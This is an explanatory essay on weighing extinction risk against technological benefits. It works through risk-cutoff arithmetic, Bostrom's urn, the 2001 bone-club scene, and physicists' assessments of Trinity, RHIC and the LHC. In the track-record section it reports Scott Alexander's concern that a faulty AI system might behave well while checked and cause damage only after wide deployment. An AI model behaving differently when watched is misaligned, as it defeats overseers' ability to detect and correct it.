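# When is a risk of human extinction acceptable? Weighing survival against the benefits of new technology

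## What does it mean to call a risk of extinction acceptable?

Some technologies could bring large gains in health, wealth or knowledge but also carry a chance, perhaps small, of killing everyone. Economists, moral philosophers and safety regulators have worked on how to weigh these gains against the risk. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) described the general problem as deciding whether civilisation should take a gamble that would greatly improve its condition if it worked and could destroy it if it failed. His cases include the first test of an atomic bomb, plans to cool the planet with particles in the stratosphere, and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with intelligence across a wide range of domains.

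A common way to decide whether to accept a risk of extinction is to ask what probability of extinction the benefits would justify. Under this trade-off framing, "justify" can mean several things, and the resulting number changes greatly with assumptions that people often leave unstated.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the probability that all human beings die, either from one event or within a stated period. Existential risk is a broader category. Its standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which people could never rebuild an advanced civilisation would count, even if the species survived for another million years. An estimate of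 existential risk therefore can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk, which may be much smaller.

The probability of extinction is a judgement based on present knowledge. Bostrom, for example, counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists later ruled this out.

### Three senses of "acceptable"

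Baum begins with a game of Russian roulette for a million dollars, with one bullet in six chambers and so about a 17% chance of death. He guesses that most of his readers would refuse to play. Someone who is broke, and ill with a disease that money could cure, might reasonably accept. But even if the prize is worth the danger to him, it would be wrong for him to point the revolver at his neighbour's head for the same million. It would still be wrong if the neighbour put up with it because he thought the gun was a toy.

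So "acceptable" can mean that people tolerate the risk, that its benefits outweigh it, or that someone may rightly impose it.

Whether people tolerate a risk is a fact about their attitudes. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator that licensed nuclear plants at the time, distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. In HSE's usage, to tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, trusting that someone controls it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. To accept a risk is to take it more or less as it stands. Much of this fits a reactor better than a one-off gamble with human survival, which leaves no later chance to reduce the risk.

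Most of the arithmetic below concerns whether benefits outweigh a risk. It may not settle the moral question of whether anyone may rightfully impose that risk. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from every person's presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. A large total benefit that goes to other people would not meet this condition. The right cannot be absolute, however. As the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out, common moral intuition forbids driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but allows it at 1 in a billion, since otherwise nobody could drive.

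Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers need to consider both whether the public accepts a technology and whether it is ethically acceptable. Studies of public attitudes miss morally important features of a technology, especially when its dangers cross borders or generations, while ethical analysis usually leaves out the opinions of the people affected. His test case is nuclear waste repositories shared by several countries. Extinction makes the problem harder because surveys cannot include the people who would never be born.

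### The basic comparison

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Let U₀ be the value of the future without the technology, U₁ its value if the technology comes into use and nothing goes fatally wrong, and d the probability that the technology kills everyone. Set the value of extinction at zero. Going ahead then has an expected value of (1 − d) × U₁, and it is the better choice when

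(1 − d) × U₁ > U₀.

Rearranging gives d < 1 − U₀/U₁. The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is still at least as good as not going ahead:

d* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses this cutoff for an economy that could adopt advanced AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, in which the value of a future is life expectancy multiplied by quality of life. Superintelligence usually means an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

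Suppose the future is worth 100 without the technology and 125 with it, if all goes well. The cutoff for an acceptable risk is then 1 − 100/125, or 20%. Going ahead has an expected value of 112.5 at a 10% risk, which is better than forgoing the technology, but only 87.5 at a 30% risk, which is worse. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two values, so it is 50% if the technology would make the future twice as good and 90% if it would make it ten times as good. Jones illustrates the 50% case with a technology that doubles everyone's lifespan.

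### Dangerous baselines, and extinction below zero

The baseline is whatever people expect to happen without the technology. Every real baseline carries some risk, unlike the perfectly safe one in the example. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He points out that forgoing superintelligence would leave 170,000 people dying every day and humanity open to other disasters.

Suppose that without the technology there is a 10% chance that something else kills everyone, and that the technology would remove this danger if it worked. Going without it is now worth only 90, and the cutoff rises to 28%. Baum considers a harsher case, in which artificial general intelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it. On survival odds alone, building it is better, because humanity has a 50% chance of surviving with it and a 40% chance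 without it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the technology removes the other danger. If the danger remains either way, it multiplies both sides of the comparison by 0.9 and cancels, so the cutoff returns to 20%. Timing matters too, since an extinction eighty years from now leaves people eighty years of life that an extinction this year would take from them.

Another alternative to going ahead today may be to go ahead later. Suppose ten years of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, but postponing the benefits would lose 5 units of value. Going now is worth 112.5, while waiting is worth 0.99 × 125 − 5, or 118.75. Going now is therefore a mistake, even though the 10% risk is well below the 20% cutoff. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply only then.

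What about the zero for extinction? Jones calls it a free normalisation, and so it is, provided that U₀ and U₁ measure how much better each future is than extinction. But someone might measure them in another unit, such as years of life for people now alive, and also think that extinction is bad in ways those years do not capture. It would end every project that outlasts a single life, for instance. Extinction then has a negative value, −E, and the cutoff becomes

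d* = (U₁ − U₀) / (U₁ + E).

If E is 100, the original 20% falls to 11%. If E is 1,000, it falls to about 2%. No finite E brings it all the way to zero, so anyone who holds that no benefit could justify any risk needs a different kind of argument. With U₀ at 100 (given survival) and U₁ at 125, the cutoffs are:

| Baseline | Extinction valued at 0 | Extinction valued at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 11% |
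| 10% chance of extinction, which the technology would remove | 28% | 20% |

### From yearly risk to total risk

A risk that recurs every year, rather than arriving all at once, can be expressed as a hazard rate, which is the probability of death or extinction per year. For example, HSE reports that in Britain around 1990, a man of 40 had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance.

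Hazard rates accumulate over time, but the total risk is less than their sum. At 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving all 40 years is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the total risk of extinction is about 33%. In general, a yearly hazard h over T years gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − h)^T.

An estimate of extinction risk needs a stated period, because a small yearly risk accumulates. Baum cites risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war, which need not cause extinction, at 0.1% to 1% a year. If those rates held for a century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be roughly 10% to 63%. To keep the risk over a century under 1%, the yearly risk must be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

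The risks from separate gambles accumulate in the same way. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that anyone open to arguments for risking extinction may keep finding new ones persuasive. Ten technologies that each carry a 5% risk of extinction together carry a risk of about 40%. This is a good reason to judge the gambles together, but it does not show that the right cutoff is zero, because a world that refused all ten would also face dangers.

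### What goes into the value of a future

To compare lives with income, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people each give up 1,000 dollars to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, they spend 10 million dollars to avoid one death on average. Jones uses about that value for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, which works out to 250,000 dollars per year of life, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. On these figures, a permanent 1% rise in consumption makes life better by about a sixth of 1% and would justify an extinction risk of about the same size. However, the value comes from choices about small risks and may be a poor guide to what people would want in return for accepting a large one.

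The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a benefit's weight falls as it moves further into the future. At 3%, a benefit 40 years away counts for about 31% of its full value, and one a century away for about 5%. Bostrom isolates pure time preference, the economists' term for caring less about something merely because it happens later. His models account separately for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Discounting gives less weight both to the centuries that extinction would destroy and to those that success would improve, so it can raise or lower the cutoff.

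Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, and many versions count only people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who would exist only if humanity survives. The two views can diverge when applied to a comparison in Jones between a disaster that is certain to kill 10% of the population and one that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each living person faces a 10% chance of death in either case, and Jones's model treats the two as equivalent. He grants that many people feel otherwise, and that their instinct could lead to lower cutoffs. On the impersonal view, one reason for this instinct is that nine-tenths of humanity would survive the first disaster and could still have descendants.

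### Estimated risk and accepted risk

The cutoff d* is the highest risk that someone would accept, and the estimate d is the risk that they think the technology carries. On this reckoning, going ahead makes sense when d is below d*. The two numbers are easy to confuse, but neither can be inferred from the other. The web page *Should we build ASI* presents a choice with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction, and it quotes AI researchers and executives on the actual danger to show that the choice is not purely hypothetical. One of them, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. This is an estimate of d, and a person could share it and still think that one in a million is the most anyone should accept.

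Two people who both estimate that a technology carries a 10% risk of human extinction will disagree about whether to develop it if one accepts a risk of up to 1% and the other up to 20%. Learning that the true risk is 8% would not resolve their disagreement. If they accepted the same maximum risk but had different estimates, research on the technology might resolve it.

People's actions are also weak evidence of the highest risk they find acceptable. A developer who estimates a 10% risk of extinction and builds the system anyway may think the benefits justify that risk. Or he may expect his rivals to build it whatever he does, and so believe that he adds little to a risk that would mostly exist without him.

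### What the answer depends on

Whether a risk of extinction is acceptable depends on the size of the benefit, the baseline (including the option of waiting) and whose lives count. It also depends on the attitude to risk. Baum imagines a machine with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population without lowering quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the machine, and he asks whether humanity should therefore be indifferent, and whether 51% would settle the matter. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. One explanation is that extra years lose value as a person has more of them, so twice as many years are worth less than twice as much.

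Who decides matters because people differ in how much risk they would accept. Bostrom reckons that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. HSE held that the final judgement on a power station belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, and people who would refuse the gamble cannot opt out if others take it.

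## What does the ape with the bone club in "2001: A Space Odyssey" show about the choice?

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, opens in Africa some four million years ago, where a small band of man-apes is starving in a drought. They do not know how to kill the tapirs they live among, a leopard preys on them, and a rival band drives them from the waterhole. One morning they wake to find a black slab, the work of aliens who never appear. Soon afterwards their leader, whom Clarke's novel of the same year calls Moon-Watcher, is picking through a skeleton when he finds that a long bone can smash a skull. The band hunts with bones and eats meat. Then it returns to the waterhole, where Moon-Watcher clubs the rival leader to death. He throws the bone into the air, and as it falls Kubrick cuts to a white spacecraft orbiting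 the Earth.

### Was the spacecraft a weapon?

*The Myth of Progress* (Poole, 2018) uses Kubrick's archive to trace how the story changed. The finished film never explains what the first spacecraft on screen are for, but an early screenplay identifies them as American and Russian bombs of a thousand megatons each. Its narrator says that hundreds of these bombs circle the planet, that they could burn its entire surface, and that nobody could expect the peace they had brought to last forever.

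Kubrick cut the narration because he had just made *Dr Strangelove*, a comedy that ends in nuclear war, and did not want to repeat himself. In the television documentary *2001: The Making of a Myth*, Clarke said that the bone turns into an orbiting bomb, but admitted that the film never makes this clear. Kloman asked Kubrick about the cut from the bone to the spacecraft for a *New York Times* article in April 1968, *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?* Kubrick called the object a spacecraft, not a bomb, but said that it differed little from the bone on an emotional level, because all technology had grown out of the "weapon-tool". So the craft began as a weapon, and Kubrick later chose to leave its purpose open.

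In the novel, Clarke writes explicitly that weapons had served mankind well for ages, but that as long as they existed man "was living on borrowed time". At the end the astronaut David Bowman, whom the aliens have remade as a "Star-Child", returns to Earth and detonates the orbiting bombs because he would prefer a cleaner sky. According to Poole, some readers thought the explosions destroyed civilisation. Clarke had meant that they saved mankind, but by 1972 he was no longer sure. The study guide Shmoop points out that the last lines about the Star-Child nearly repeat those about Moon-Watcher, who is also master of the world and doesn't yet know what to do with it.

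### The club as a bargain

In Sloan Science and Film's interview *The Spark*, Anders Sandberg, then studying existential risk at Oxford, came close to reading the scene as a trade-off. He said the violent impulses that appear when the apes take up bones might be "something necessary to move onwards", but he did not say how much danger would be acceptable in order to do so. The scene still illustrates the trade-off well, because the tool that feeds the band also kills, and its remote descendants include weapons that might end the species.

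Seen this way, taking up the bone looks like an easy decision, mostly because the band is so desperate. Suppose a secure future is worth 100 to the band, and without the club it has a 90% chance of dying out. Its future without the club is then worth 10, so by the formula for the risk cutoff, it should accept up to a 90% chance that the club itself destroys the band. People who can build a space station are not that desperate, so their cutoff is much lower unless a new technology would improve their future enormously. Someone who uses the film to defend a dangerous invention therefore has to show that the alternative is as bad as the drought.

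The film also makes it seem that the apes could not have had meat without murder. Kubrick insisted that killing and tools arrive together. In Clarke's early drafts, the man-apes already fight each other, ineffectively, before the aliens arrive, and in the published novel they rout their rivals largely by parading a leopard's head on a stick. Kubrick was following Robert Ardrey's bestseller *African Genesis* (1961), which popularised the anthropologist Raymond Dart's "killer ape" theory. According to Kelly Lagor's 2025 essay in Asimov's, Dart and Ardrey believed that our ancestors became human by giving up placid vegetarianism for violent meat-eating. Poole notes that professional anthropologists rejected Dart's view even at the time.

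So the scene is poor evidence that a technology's benefits can't be had without its dangers. Sometimes the two are partly linked. Reactors and atomic bombs rely on the same physics, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors is closer to having a bomb, though many countries run reactors and have no bombs.

### What Moon-Watcher could not know

Moon-Watcher could not have foreseen orbiting bombs. To weigh a risk, you need a rough idea of what might go wrong and how likely it is, and he had none. So we can judge how picking up the bone turned out, but not whether it was a wise risk. People now deciding about a technology that might kill everyone are more like the physicists who worried, before the first atomic test, that it might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists had a specific fear and could try to calculate whether it was justified.

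The ape's club could not have wiped out the species. The danger came from a long series of later inventions, and at many points people could have chosen differently. It would be odd to count the risk of nuclear war against the first hunt, because that ignores the decisions people made in between.

Kubrick told Kloman that now that people have the means to obliterate life on Earth, careful planning and reasonable cooperation won't be enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe. In effect, he was claiming that the risk adds up over the years until catastrophe is nearly certain, which is true only if the yearly risk never falls much. People can reduce that risk by dismantling weapons, without first evolving into something like the film's Star-Child.

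The gains and the dangers also fell on different generations. Moon-Watcher's band got food immediately, while the bombs threatened people who lived millions of years later. Those people have little reason to wish he had left the bone on the ground, since in the story they would never have existed if his band had starved. A technology that could kill everyone within a few decades would instead endanger many of the people who hoped to benefit from it, and there might be no later generations to be grateful for it.

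### Only survivors can look back

The rival leader killed with the club at the waterhole would presumably have judged it differently from the audience, who are descended from the band that killed him. Any judgment of past dangers is biased in the same way, because it leaves out the views of the people who lost most.

With extinction the bias is total, because a species that dies out leaves nobody to record it. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants each develop ten dangerous technologies. If each technology carries a 5% risk of extinction, about 599 of the planets will still have inhabitants at the end. If the risk is 20%, about 107 will. In both cases, because of this selection effect, the historians on every planet that is still inhabited will report that their species survived all ten technologies.

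There is serious disagreement about how far this undermines the evidence. Suppose the historians don't know whether the risk was 5% or 20%. On one view, they can learn nothing from their clean record, since they could not have observed any other. On another, the record favours the lower risk by between five and six to one, because the lower risk would leave that many times more survivors.

Even on the more generous view, the record is too short to prove much. If people had introduced a hundred dangerous technologies without going extinct, and we counted each as a fair trial, the result would still be compatible (by the usual 95% standard) with an extinction risk of about 3% per technology. A thousand would lower that figure only to about 0.3%, so history is of very little help to someone whose cutoff is one in a million.

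The selection effect hides extinctions, but not disasters that kill a third of humanity and leave billions of witnesses. No invention has ever caused a disaster of that size. This is real evidence that a failure big enough to kill everyone is very unlikely, at least for technologies whose failures come in every size, with small accidents much more common than large ones.

### The track record of technology

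Many people would draw a more cheerful lesson from the bone and the spacecraft. Our ancestors adopted dangerous technologies such as fire, metal blades, steam boilers and electricity, and almost nobody would now give them up. The people who warned against new inventions were usually wrong, and where they succeeded in stopping them, others suffered as a result.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They objected to meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and were certain that they were saving the world. In Aaronson's account, they drove up the cost of nuclear power until societies burned more fossil fuel instead, and so helped cause the climate crisis. Alexander agrees, and thinks that building reactors at full speed might have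 led to one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution.

Aaronson is right that the activists compared nuclear power with alternatives that were already killing people, and that few of them counted those deaths. His history is debatable, since reactors also became expensive for reasons that had little to do with protesters, such as high interest rates. Those uncounted deaths are a strong argument against treating refusal as the safe option, but a much weaker argument for accepting a risk of extinction, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world untouched.

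That is roughly where Alexander parts company with people who apply the nuclear example to advanced AI. Other technologies, he argues, "fail in predictable and limited ways". A faulty aeroplane crashes, and engineers study the wreckage. His fear is that a faulty AI system might behave well for as long as people were checking it, and do its damage only once millions of copies were running. He also thinks that we may look at the particular case instead of relying on the average. If Osama bin Laden had opened a laboratory to breed a supervirus, he could not have defended it by pointing out that science usually does more good than harm. (Alexander adds a gambler's rule, that one should never stake everything on a single bet, even a very good one.)

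"Predictable" is too strong. Alexander lists thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and both harms came as a surprise. People mostly recovered because the damage was limited and they had time to notice it and stop. So the track record is a reason to favour new technology by default when people could correct a failure, but it is much weaker evidence about technologies whose failures they could not correct. Alexander concedes that opponents of every invention may have some story about why the one they oppose is the exception, but the story has to survive scrutiny. A critic of reactors who said in 1975 that a meltdown could end the human race would have been making a false claim about physics.

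### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom generalises the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People have drawn many white and grey balls and no black one so far, but the urn may still contain one. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

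His best-known example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large and expensive plants to produce. Only governments have managed it, and other governments can often detect the attempt. The example imagines that anyone could instead release the atom's energy by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No state could ban metal, glass and batteries. If even one adult in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 5,000 such people in a world with five billion adults.

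Physicists in the early 1930s could not have known that nuclear bombs would be so hard to make. Bostrom argues that humanity escaped disaster because of this convenient fact of physics rather than our ancestors' good judgement. Moon-Watcher, the ape in the film, was arguably lucky too, because the weapon he discovered was a club, which could not wipe out his species.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. This is far short of extinction, since easy nukes might ruin every large city and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive in the countryside.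 The clean record is therefore stronger evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis than against extinction, because people would have survived a disaster on this smaller scale and recorded it.

The urn metaphor gives no probability for the next draw. It also leaves out that some technologies make others less dangerous, as vaccines do for engineered diseases, so deciding to stop drawing would have dangers of its own. Bostrom does not recommend stopping. It would be better to examine each ball before taking it out, and sometimes people can. But examining easy nukes would itself have caused the catastrophe, because the experiment that showed how little a bomb required would also have shown everyone how to build one.

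## How did physicists decide whether an experiment might destroy the world?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb heated some air enough to start this reaction, and that air then heated the air next to it, fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Teller raised this fear and spread it. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton.

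Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that he worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who was better at calculations, and Konopinski's work settled the matter for Bethe.

### The energy balance

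The now-public version of that work, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico. The reasoning before the test was probably similar but may not have been identical.

A patch of burning air keeps burning only if fusion supplies energy faster than the patch loses it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass energy to the electrons around them. The electrons give off this energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most pessimistic assumptions they could. They supposed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic plausible one.

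Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of only about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, and the Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. Very hot electrons would also lose extra energy to light through Compton scattering. In the summary reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicists conclude that this makes a chain reaction in air impossible.

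On their last page they are less confident. They allow that the calculation may have missed some more complicated way of burning, and they call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Baum takes this as a sign that the risk gave them pause. The risk did not worry everyone equally. Bethe said that at the test he thought only about whether the bomb's initiator would work. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Enrico Fermi, hours before the test, jokingly took bets on whether a success would destroy the world. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was also watching. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

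### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure from this episode appeared in 1959, in the novelist Pearl Buck's American Weekly article about her interview with Compton. In her account, he would not have gone ahead if the chance of the explosion vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's article changes the figure to one in three million.

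The evidence for the three-in-a-million figure is poor. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the Los Alamos analysis gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability, and that the figure cannot be derived from that ratio. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had given a different explanation, that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

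Kent still thinks that Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck in print. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because Compton died only three years later and many people leave misquotations alone. Compton's 1956 memoir sets a stricter test, with no number in it. In a passage that the campaign group CND Salisbury (2025) takes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, Compton wrote that the bombs "must never be made" without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives a different account, in which fear of a German bomb left Compton and Oppenheimer feeling that they had to press ahead, and they tried to quantify the danger as they went.

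The famous limit rests on one journalist's report, made seventeen years after the conversation at Berkeley. The report may fairly reflect the risk that Compton, looking back, thought tolerable, but it is not evidence that anyone calculated such a risk or that the project ever adopted a limit. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposed "Compton constant" for AI after the limit.

If Compton did mean it, the limit was generous in terms of expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. But the limit is strict under the simplest formula for the risk cutoff, which counts extinction as zero. Under that formula, a limit of three in a million suits a project that would improve the future by only three parts in a million. Compton surely thought that beating Hitler to the bomb mattered more than that, so he must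 have put extinction far below zero. This fits another line in the memoir, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

The case for taking the risk had also changed by the time of the test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered. Baum describes the benefit at that stage as a quicker Japanese surrender without an invasion. That was a large benefit, but not the one that had weighed on Compton in 1942.

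### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

The next well-known scare concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999 a reader of Scientific American asked whether it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned another possibility, a strangelet, but said that a disaster of that kind was "not plausible". Newspapers gave more attention to the possible disaster than to his view that it was implausible. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

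Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster. Large amounts of strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Very small lumps would have to last for a while. The collider, RHIC, would have to be able to make one. The lump would also need a negative charge, so that it attracted the positively charged nuclei around it, absorbed them and grew until it had converted the Earth. They thought each condition unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason why a collision would produce such a lump.

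They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it. The committee estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on its surface, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven machine. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

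The comparison is imperfect because RHIC's energies are higher and gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. A cosmic ray also hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produced would fly off at great speed and might break up before it could do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and might produce a strangelet that is nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz at the European laboratory CERN therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. This argument fails if a strangelet could live long enough to destroy the Earth but would decay before reaching a star.

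*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN. That gives the CERN group's favourable verdict only a little more weight, because CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions too.

Jaffe and colleagues responded to worries about these gaps by arguing that no one can set a limit on the risk if critics may make arbitrarily pessimistic assumptions about physics. They based their case on theory and used the Moon's survival as supporting evidence.

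### Kent's arithmetic

Both groups turned their observations into upper bounds on the risk. Kent's complaint was that they had called these bounds reassuring without multiplying them by the number of people who would die. The world's population was then about 6 billion. For a disaster that destroyed the Earth quickly, the figures over RHIC's planned ten years are:

| Source of the bound | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
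|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But he argues that anyone who relies on the limit alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. Kent doubts that any government would have authorised RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. On ordinary assumptions about risk aversion, a chance of killing everyone is no better than killing the expected number of people for certain. De Rújula called multiplying the probability by the number of deaths "absurd", but gave no reason that Kent found persuasive. A persuasive reason is hard to find,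 because regulators do this calculation all the time.

Kent suspects that good physicists found the bounds comforting because they asked whether the Moon's survival ruled out a near-certain disaster at RHIC, rather than whether it ruled out a small risk of one. If cosmic rays would have produced N dangerous strangelets on the Moon on average, its chance of surviving is e⁻ᴺ. A near-certain disaster at RHIC would imply an N in the tens of thousands or more, so the Moon's survival rules that out. But on the committee's most cautious assumptions, a 1 in 100,000 risk at RHIC implies an N of about one. The Moon would then have a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival doesn't rule out a risk of that size. The first draft of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed such remarks and said that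 it would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

The CERN paper made a similar mistake when it inferred that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. A bound of 2 in a billion per year allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

Kent then looked for a standard that regulators already used. British policy on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk from a disposal site below one in a million, for accidents that might kill about five people. That is five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing this by a world population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ on the yearly risk of killing everybody. This is about two million times stricter than the CERN bound, and Kent would set the limit lower still if future generations count.

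Kent partly accepts the objection that this leaves out the benefits. Physics sometimes leads to discoveries that save many lives, and even a small chance of such a discovery could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But then the laboratory should say that the benefits justify the risk, not that the risk is negligible.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed another standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent sees no reason why one danger should excuse another that people could easily avoid. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend it by saying that far more people die of old age. The main CERN bound narrowly fails the test anyway.

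Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading writer on law and economics, included the benefits of the experiment in his analysis. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he valued the loss from human extinction at 600 trillion dollars, which he considered conservative, and assumed that RHIC had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. That gives an expected cost of 60 million dollars a year, which can be compared with the machine's running costs and the value of its physics.

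Cost-benefit analysis is more useful than declaring the risk negligible, but its answer depends almost entirely on its inputs. Posner's price for extinction works out at 100,000 dollars for each person then alive. At 10 million dollars a life, close to what economists now use for Americans, the expected cost is 6 billion dollars a year, which no collider could justify. With Posner's price and the CERN bound, the expected cost is 1.2 million dollars, which the benefits of a collider could easily exceed. The value of the physics is nearly as uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis therefore directs the argument to the right questions but doesn't settle it, and the probability is the most important input.

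### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the fear of black holes. Under some theories with extra dimensions, it could make microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it, and critics asked what would happen if it did not exist.

In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. First, several separate lines of theory imply that tiny black holes decay. Second, if they don't decay, cosmic rays must have been making them for billions of years, and any with an electric charge would have become stuck inside the Earth. Since the Earth survives, a dangerous black hole would have to be stable and also shed its charge quickly, and known physics makes that combination unlikely. Third, even if a black hole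 did both, in some versions of the theory it would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. In the other versions, black holes made by cosmic rays would have lodged in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see are very old.

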